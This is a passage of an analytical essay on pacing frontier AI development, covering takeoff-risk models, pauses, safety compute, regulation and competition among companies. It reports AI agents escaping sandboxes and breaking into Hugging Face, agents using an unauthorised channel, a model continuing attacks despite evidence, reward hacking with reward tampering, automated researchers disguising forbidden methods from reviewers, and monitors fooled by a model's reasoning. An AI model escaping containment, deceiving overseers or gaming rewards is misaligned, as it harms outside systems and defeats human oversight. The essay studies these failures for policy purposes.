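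Slower research is worth less when takeoff is short. For an 18-month takeoff, Gan estimates that the knowledge gained from arriving a month later reduces the total hazard by 0.108, while the added exposure increases it by 0.026. For a nine-month takeoff with the same overall risk, the figures are 0.110 and 0.064. The net benefit of the month falls by almost half because the same risk is spread over less time, so each extra month of exposure adds more hazard.

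### Early or late

In the model, a full-speed takeoff takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point of the capability scale and only about three more to cover the second half. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the hazard falls in that second half. The average hazard per month is therefore about 15 times as high in the last three months as in the months before.

In the model, the leader does better to spend its months at the beginning than to save them for the end, provided the rate of safety learning is constant. The next table compares a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff with one at the halfway point, again with no growth in compute during the pause.

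| | Pause at the start | Pause at halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard before the pause | 0 | 0.35 |
| Hazard during the pause | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Hazard after the pause | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| **Total hazard** | **0.51** | **1.12** |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | **40%** | **67%** |

A leader that waits until halfway through takeoff has already taken a quarter of the total risk without the extra knowledge. It then spends a year alongside a much more dangerous system. The existing system adds about 0.2 per cent a month to the hazard at the start of takeoff, but more than 5 per cent a month at halfway, before further safety research lowers that rate.

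The leader could take the halfway system out of use, which would remove most of the hazard during the pause. With learning at the usual rate, this would lower the risk from 67 to about 51 per cent, which is still higher than with an early pause. Safety researchers would also lose their most capable assistant.

#### Better models, faster research

The main reason to wait before slowing down is that more capable AI systems can help with safety work. The AI Futures Project argues that a leader should care most about slowing down late in takeoff, because its AI systems will then be able to do more of the work on alignment and on how to govern AI. Gan's calculation leaves out this effect because it assumes a constant rate of safety learning.

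In the model, a 12-month pause at halfway would match one at the start only if safety research were about four times as fast at halfway as at the start. Capability research speeds up by more than that. At halfway it is about 7.6 times as fast as at the start, because the AI is better (a factor of 3.2) and there is more compute (a factor of 2.4).

If safety research gained the full 7.6-fold speed-up, a late pause would leave a 35 per cent risk, which is lower than an early pause would leave. If it gained only the 3.2-fold speed-up from better AI, a late pause would leave a 44 per cent risk, slightly higher than an early one. The choice between early and late depends on whether AI speeds up alignment research nearly as much as capabilities research. That seems doubtful, because researchers can score a capability experiment automatically but have to judge for themselves whether an AI system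 is hiding something.

A late pause is also harder to carry out. The leader has about three months between the halfway point of takeoff and its end, and no clear sign will mark the halfway point. A government that needs three months to agree on a pause would miss the most dangerous part of takeoff. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project recognise a similar problem at the start of takeoff, since AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it has automated programming. Politicians who plan to pause later may also change their minds.

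Cutting compute may not slow the final months enough. Greenblatt points out that progress will naturally be fastest when the leader most wants to slow it, so even a five- or tenfold cut might not gain much calendar time. In Gan's model, a tenfold cut in research compute at the halfway point would stretch the last three months to about eight. Five extra months would be useful, but a government that expected the cut to slow research tenfold would have planned for more than two extra years.

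The risk of theft also favours pausing early. A system halfway through takeoff is far more valuable to a spy than one at the start, and if the leader pauses there for a year, spies have that long to steal it. Pausing earlier helps only if the leader uses the time to improve its security before it has so much to lose.

Starting too early also wastes time. If the United States slowed down well before AI could automate programming, it would mostly lengthen the approach to takeoff, when the danger is lower and AI systems are less helpful. It might also begin takeoff with a smaller lead. The AI Futures Project's forecasters are confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI can automate programming, which their median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start it immediately, but they all want a moderate trial so that governments and companies can learn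 how to pace AI development.

The best use of a short lead is probably to keep most of it until AI automates programming, then start spending it promptly. Starting this early gives up some help from more capable AI, but the leader doesn't have to recognise the right moment within a three-month window. A leader with a year to spend could also hold back a few months in case a clear warning comes later, such as an AI system being caught trying to sabotage its successor. A leader with only one or two usable months would have little to hold back.

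### Buying safety with compute

A leader can also free up compute for safety research by serving fewer customers. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute for safety research from 5 to 20 per cent makes safety learning one and a half times as fast. With capability research unchanged, the risk falls from 75 to about 51 per cent. A pause at the start of takeoff would have to last about eight months to lower the risk as much.

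The extra compute would come from customers, whose share would fall from 45 to 30 per cent. The company would give up perhaps a third of what it could sell, but takeoff would still last 18 months and the lead over China would stay the same. For a country with only one usable month, this looks much better than a long pause.

The result depends on Gan's assumption that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If safety research is short of good ideas or skilled people, extra chips may achieve less. Competing companies might also respond to lower risk by speeding up their capability research, which would undo part of the gain.

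### Rules that cost days

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks the safety rules American legislators were considering in 2025 would cost far less than a pause. The rules would have made the largest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. Alexander put the combined annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do such tests, at about $20 million. He assumed a company might spend $25 million on similar work of its own, whereas training OpenAI's next major model might cost $25 billion or more.

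On those figures, testing adds about 0.1 per cent to the cost of training. People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 per cent, and he added another 1 per cent for possible later requirements such as outside audits. With about 2 per cent added, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

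Alexander's rate is one to two years of lead for a tenfold compute advantage. If each equal ratio of compute is worth the same amount of time, the fall from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days. If he had underestimated the cost of the rules by a factor of five, so that they added 10 per cent to training costs, the loss would be two weeks to a month. Ten burdens of that size, compounded, would shorten the lead by five to ten months, or about two-fifths.

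#### The cost of friction

Rohit Krishnan replies in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that direct costs are the wrong thing to count, because other employees have to answer testers' and lawyers' questions, wait for their approval and change plans, which slows the organisation down. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees work in the legal department. He thinks the department burdens the business far more than its 2.5 per cent share of staff would suggest. Strict rules might also put off talented young researchers.

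If friction slowed research by 10 per cent throughout an 18-month takeoff, the lead would shrink by 1.8 months according to the simple slowdown formula, compared with Alexander's few days. That would be more than the one usable month in the cautious calculation. Friction is also a bad way to spend a lead, because the same paperwork may hold up safety researchers.

But Krishnan has no measurement of the slowdown, at Facebook or at an AI company. He also accepts that Facebook's lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth the delay. His example shows that Alexander's 1 to 2 per cent could be far too low, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

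Krishnan also argues that the answer depends on the kind of race. If AI begins to improve itself and the race is close, every month matters, and rules that meaningfully slow American companies could be disastrous. If America has a lasting tenfold advantage in compute, even a six-month delay might be acceptable. He doubts that AI will improve itself without human involvement and time to adjust, and he thinks sensible safety work can help. He mainly objects to judging "AI safety regulation" as a whole, because its effects depend on which rule a government adopts.

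Some rules might even lengthen the usable lead. Alexander points out that California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Suppose a theft would shorten the lead by three months, and a security rule cuts the probability of theft from one in three to one in four. The rule then saves a quarter of a month on average, or about a week, which is slightly more than the total delay Alexander expects from all the rules. Krishnan replies that companies already have strong reasons to protect models worth billions of dollars. But having strong reasons doesn't mean they can keep out a foreign government, and Parrack notes that RAND found in 2024 that they were not on course to do so without help.

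Alexander's rules barely slow capability research, so they would not create the months in Gan's table. Testing and security may make a takeoff safer, but a leader that adopted only these rules would spend less than a week of its lead.

### Pacing that pays for itself

Parrack suggests that an AI company may lose little or no time in the long run by slowing down. A company that rushes may waste training runs, have to stop after an accident or cancel a product it can't release safely. If a slower pace prevents such setbacks, the company could reach its goal at about the same time, or even sooner.

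OpenAI is Parrack's main example. In the summer of 2026 its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also got into a non-public Australian Medicare statistics portal. The company has since warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed at least one frontier company, OpenAI, by weeks to months.

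Pacing saves time only if it prevents more delay than it causes. A company working at 90 per cent of full speed for a year loses 1.2 months, so the slower pace must prevent 1.2 months of stoppages to make up for it. At 75 per cent, it must prevent three months. OpenAI's setbacks were large enough that a slower pace could plausibly have prevented 1.2 months of stoppages, and perhaps three.

Parrack's evidence shows how much delay setbacks cause, but not that a slower pace would have prevented them. OpenAI might have avoided some of the incidents by securing its test environments better while training at the same speed. A company could also train more slowly and still leave its agents poorly contained. Slowing down saves time only if the company uses the slower months to find and fix faults that would otherwise have forced it to stop.

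While OpenAI paused, other American companies could continue, so America's lead over China probably shrank by less than OpenAI's delay. A rule that slowed every American company to prevent a setback at one would use up more of that lead than it saved, unless the others were also about to have accidents.

The argument is therefore most convincing for modest pacing by companies already running into trouble. A company would recover all the time lost to a 12-month pause only if it had been heading for a year of stoppages. But avoiding stoppages does offset some of the time lost in the first month or two, which Gan's table suggests are worth at least as much as any later months. Even a company that doubts the larger dangers has a commercial reason to slow down a little, because a forced stop comes at a time it didn't choose and may leave its customers without a promised product.

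## What the extra time is used for

Slowing down makes AI safer only if people use the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the question about earlier calls for a pause was always what to do with the extra time. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because that year's models couldn't act coherently as agents or seriously deceive, cheat or hack. He compares looking for such faults in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do have these faults, and Amodei calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

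People who wanted to slow down earlier can answer that much of the work never needed advanced models. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in which laboratories would agree on shared safety protocols, and for governments to speed up regulation. Legislation is slow, and Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, a response to his January essay, notes that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 but California didn't pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Companies could also have built safer test environments years ago. Several of the security failures of 2026 came from ordinary network setup mistakes, which engineers can prevent without knowing why a model misbehaves.

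Amodei's answer is stronger for alignment research, because researchers can't study a fault that no existing model has. But some faults may appear only in models more capable than today's, which limits what his extra year could achieve. So a leader has some reason to spread its extra months over several generations of models rather than use them all on one.

### Work that takes time

Investigators need time to find out why a model misbehaved. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company had built the tests and left internet access on by mistake, although the models' instructions said there was none. The models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated, so Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

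Anthropic later reran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its attack and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the internet was real hardly affected what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. A company that had accepted the first explanation would have corrected the network settings without fixing the fault in the model.

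Developers then have to change how they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of practice tasks with such loopholes. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. It had not misbehaved to that degree before this training. This is good evidence that repairing practice tasks lowers risk, though Anthropic doesn't believe that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

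Independent evaluators can find faults a developer has missed, which is useful if the developer will hold back a model that fails. Anthropic's own checks before release gave no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave. Anthropic didn't find the earliest of the four incidents, from January 2026, until August. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office noted that Anthropic began reviewing its tests only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and said it saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

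Securing model weights protects the public as well as the lead, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. Parrack lists time to improve security against foreign spies as one of the main benefits of pacing. In spring 2026, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold its weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

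Public deliberation lowers risk if it produces rules that careless companies have to follow, or emergency plans that governments can carry out. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter asking for the option to gain time. Reece (2026) quotes the letter as saying the time would be for dealing with emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight.

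### What more staff and chips can speed up

Extra computing power helps most when a job divides into many independent pieces. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts of model activity and left out some it should have included. The company then scanned 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which is more than people could have read in any reasonable time. The second search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

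Other work has to happen in order. Developers must find a fault before they can fix it, and retrain the model before they can test the fix. The test may also be slow. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of work by the model, and running a thousand copies at once would not make any single run finish sooner. METR's independent investigation of the incidents has an initial term of eight weeks. Eight times the staff could not finish it in one week, because investigators decide what to examine next based on what they have already found.

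In human review, extra staff can partly substitute for extra time. By spring 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors were flagging faulty practice tasks faster than people could judge them, so more reviewers would have helped. But some reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms, and hiring quickly might have made that worse.

A simple calculation shows how much the fixed steps matter. Suppose that a safety programme normally takes 12 months, and that extra resources make a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast. The programme then takes

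12 × (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*) months.

If half the work in a 12-month programme becomes ten times as fast, the programme still takes 6.6 months. If four-fifths of the work does, it takes about 3.4 months. Even unlimited computing power could not bring these totals below 6 and 2.4 months, the time needed for the work that does not speed up.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems that do alignment research could raise both *p* and *k*. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well current systems do this research. Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, which would benefit if its models proved good at it.

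The study covered ten failures:

- deception
- sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief)
- power seeking
- reward hacking
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- social bias
- violating privacy
- jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request)
- prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in the material the model is processing)

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy checked the code. The method was then used to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate evaluator scored the result, and the five copies shared what they had learned. A search could last up to 48 hours.

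The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a model's score on a test from 40 to 70 per cent had closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean over three to five tests of each failure, so a method that made no difference on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

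For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for the humans.

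The comparison favours the AI because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest, and suggest that people should choose the tests and refine the most promising methods that AI finds.

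In a test closer to the work of a frontier company, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to reduce, so the result doesn't mean that 60 hours can replace most of Anthropic's alignment training.

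#### How much time they save

These tools could cut the search for a fix from weeks to days when researchers already know the fault and have a good test for it. They save much less time when nobody has noticed the fault. Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to appear only during work that lasts days, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment research will then speed up less than capability research, which would weaken the case for saving a pause until late in takeoff.

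People also have to decide whether to trust the results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The researchers point out that their AI systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, so one that tried harder might succeed.

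Even an honest automated researcher could be wrong in ways that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear measure of success, and that people and AI systems could miss the same systematic errors. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not safe. Something similar happened on a small scale when Anthropic tested whether a new monitor would have caught the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor read the model's reasoning, accepted the model's claim that the targets were simulated, and raised no alarm.

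Automated research shortens a pause only to the extent that people can check the results quickly. For well-understood faults, they can do much of the checking with hidden tests. Checking a claim that a new kind of system has no dangerous goals would still take slow human work, and a leader that skipped that work to save months could end up less safe than one with no automated help.

### The pauses of 2026

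OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after their models had escaped control. The best-known case, the Hugging Face break-in, began in July while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites METR's findings that about 1,200 AI agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in.

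Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Pause | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
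| Anthropic, July–August | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training; some of it was still on hold on 31 August | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Sales of existing products |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
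| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller experiments and product releases |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during its August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the work as securing research environments, monitoring more of the models' reasoning and advancing alignment research. The security work was not enough to prevent another research model from using a configuration error to reach the internet in September, and OpenAI stopped again.

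This time OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these and restarted training on 1 October with internet access cut off.

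The attacks show that the second pause removed real weaknesses, but OpenAI assessed its own repairs. METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in a separate review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The repairs also make it harder for a model to escape but do not make it less inclined to try.

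Anthropic used its summer pause to build a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect. It also moved its riskiest hacking tests to more secure sandboxes and asked outside testers to check for internet access before each test. In later trials, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's models have improved too. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The August pause can't explain the whole improvement, because Opus 5 dates from July. Anthropic suspects that better training tasks helped. If so, some of the improvement came from an earlier stoppage in April, when the company froze changes to those tasks for about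 a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and put the faulty ones back only after repairing them.

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is different because no incident forced it. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment before training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. In early December it was too soon to know whether the next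 model would be safer.

Most of this work goes into containing or repairing the models companies already have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, companies could finish all of this work and still be unprepared for the systems they are trying to build.

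### Signs that a lead is being wasted

A pause in training frees chips, and a company that wanted to use the time for safety would give a good part of them to safety research. If safety's share of compute stays the same, the freed chips have probably gone to customers or to other capability work. Staff numbers are weaker evidence of how the time is used, because reassigned staff can make a company safer without adding to alignment research. Anthropic, for example, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in an effort starting in April.

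Release criteria should also change once a company has learned that its old tests missed something. Anthropic has added tests for the behaviour behind its incidents, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for research jobs that use AI agents, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. In September, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6 Astra's successor, which the Wall Street Journal reported had done worse in safety tests. Giving up a finished product is stronger evidence of changed criteria than a new policy is, because it costs the company money.

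The time can also go into products. In spring, Anthropic stopped developing most new features while its engineers worked on security. It then released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. These releases show that the November delay has so far cost the company little in sales. They don't prove that the delay is a sham, since it affects a later model and Anthropic is also holding back some newer models until it can better detect misuse.

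Tech Trenches' better objection is that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and the company decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. Its stock-market prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, so the delay is probably real, but that doesn't show how the staff are using the extra time.

A pause is easier to judge if the company states its conditions for restarting beforehand. In its spring security effort, Anthropic set conditions each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers stay below a shared capability limit until they can monitor their models better. Anthropic says it will extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If it restarts training on schedule with the security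 work unfinished, it will have used six weeks of its lead without meeting its own standard.

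## Common standards for competing companies in democracies

The American companies that lead China in AI are also competing with one another. Suppose one of them is eight months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory and six weeks ahead of its closest American competitor. If it spends three months on safety work while everyone else continues at full speed, it will still be five months ahead of China, but six weeks behind the American competitor. It could lose customers and investors long before China caught up with the United States.

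Anthropic's own rules reflect this problem. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An eight-month lead over China doesn't meet that condition when another American company is only weeks behind.

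Anthropic's six-week delay, announced in November, shows that it will sometimes let close competitors catch up anyway. But six weeks is far less than the year or two Amodei wants for alignment work, and he does not propose that Anthropic take that time alone.

### Why three companies race

Gan's takeoff model also has a version with three competing companies. Each company chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps it fixed throughout takeoff. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. If they survive, each keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half the total value at stake.

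Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by about 1.08, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance, and one six weeks ahead has a 36 per cent chance. If the second company spends three months on safety work and falls six weeks behind both rivals, its chance drops to 31 per cent.

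Gan works out when a company would accept arriving one month later. The delay lowers its expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent, of which 2.5 comes from worse odds and 0.25 from getting the money later. Only a third of the danger comes from this company's systems, so slowing down alone brings it only a third of the safety it would get if all three companies slowed down by the same amount.

So the company accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the total hazard by at least three times 2.75 per cent, or 0.0825. For *N* companies, the condition is

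*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *V* is the fall in total hazard from one more month of delay, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), κ is the value of a head start (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of the total value (0.5).

If a common rule delays all three companies equally, no company's odds change and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The condition is then *V* ≥ *r*, or 0.0025. A racing company demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the companies would if they decided together.

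The next table shows the results when a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 per cent risk. The two middle rows each leave out one of the reasons for racing.

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early wins no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
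| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize achieves 63 of the 69 percentage points of improvement that a common rule would achieve. But if each company first counts all the danger it creates, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the total improvement. The contest and the uncounted danger strengthen each other, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the harm it does gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65 per cent of the improvement, or 44 per cent if the full-speed risk is 25 per cent.

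These percentages describe the model better than the industry, because Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their compute into capability research and then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is.

#### When one company holds back

If one company cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the one a rule binding all three would bring. If one company cuts its share to 10 per cent, the risk is 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do so.

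In the model, when one company slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize is large compared with the business that each company keeps whether or not it wins. Otherwise, they speed up. The prize must be worth more than three times as much as that business if there are three companies, and more than eight times as much if there are four.

A promise by all three companies to slow down would not last without enforcement either, because a company that secretly arrived six months earlier than the common rule allowed would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 per cent.

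#### When a rule covers safety but not speed

A government might instead require every company to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety research and let them set their own pace. In Gan's model, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on capability research would lower it to 4.1 per cent.

The gap is so large partly because safer systems make racing more attractive. The companies raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, which by Gan's equations cancels about a quarter of the benefit of the extra safety research. The increase also leaves no compute for customers. Companies in the model earn nothing from customers during takeoff, but real companies need the revenue and would probably speed up less. The requirement might therefore work better in practice than in the model, although companies would still have a reason to race.

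### A rule that fits inside the lead

Gan's model has no foreign rival. Under the common rule, takeoff ends 51 months later than it would in a race. This delay is more than twice the 24-month lead at the top of Anthropic's target for 2028, and more than six times the present lead of six to eight months. Unless China slowed down too, it would probably overtake the United States years before an American takeoff on this schedule ended.

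A domestic rule therefore has to delay the end of takeoff by no more than the buffer. The next table shows what a common rule could achieve under different limits on that delay. The 12-month and 51-month rows are Gan's results, and the rows for shorter delays come from the same equations.

| Delay that the rule may cause | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
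| 1 month | 42% | 73% |
| 6 months | 19% | 61% |
| 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| 51 months | 0.06% | 6% |

Most of the benefit in Gan's main comparison comes from lead time that the United States does not have. With six usable months, a common rule would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 14 percentage points instead of 69. That is still a large reduction, and the companies would gain little of it if they kept racing each other.

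One of Gan's remedies, having every company immediately publish everything it learns about making AI more capable, works only when there is no foreign rival. No company could get ahead of the others, so the companies in the model would voluntarily slow down to the pace of the common rule. But Chinese laboratories could read the findings too, so the policy would end the domestic race while giving away the lead over China. Companies could share findings only with one another, but then the secrecy of every finding would depend on the company with the worst security.

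### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

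In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The leaders of such firms could sincerely warn about the danger while spending billions on making AI more capable.

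Gan reaches a similar result but assumes that each new company brings its own compute instead of taking a share from the others. Two companies put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 per cent risk. With three, the risk is 75 per cent. Four companies put 95 per cent into capability research, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 per cent.

These results could justify mergers, but a merger would also concentrate power and give customers less choice. A common rule can relieve some of the same pressure while the companies stay separate. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find some merit in a publicly supported project that puts safety before speed, which could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

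Limiting every firm's total resources can backfire. Below the critical number, extra resources make firms less likely to cause a catastrophe because they can do more safety work, but above it they make a catastrophe more likely. Nobody knows which side of that number the American industry is on. A cap on capability research is therefore safer than a cap on all computing power, because companies can use the freed chips for safety work or for customers.

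### What each kind of rule binds

A government can regulate what AI companies disclose, how they test their systems, how much risk they take or how fast they advance. Most existing rules deal with disclosure and testing.

| Design | What it binds | Who checks | Effect on speed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Publication of safety plans and reports of incidents | Regulators and the public | None directly | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 |
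| Outside audit | A company's controls or a model's test results | An auditor or approved tester | Some, if a failed test can block a release | White House Accord, SB 813 |
| Embedded evaluator | Safety practices during training | Outsiders with employee-like access | None unless combined with a limit | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Safety case with a risk ceiling | The estimated risk from each company | Outside assessors and the government | Stops work that would exceed the ceiling | AI Futures Project's proposal |
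| Limit on research compute or progress | Capability research itself | Inspectors with access to computing records | Direct | Gan's common rule |

#### Disclosure and testing

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) lists Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, as another transparency measure that Anthropic helped to pass. He says such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Regulators learn more about the risks this way, but the laws don't limit how fast a company can train its next model.

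The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and they cover American companies that offer their models in Europe. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Act may delay the release of a model that needs more safety work, but it doesn't set a common pace for research.

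By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He proposed that the United States regulate advanced AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

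The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government had authorised and inspected. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a version of the private approach. Under its first draft, the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

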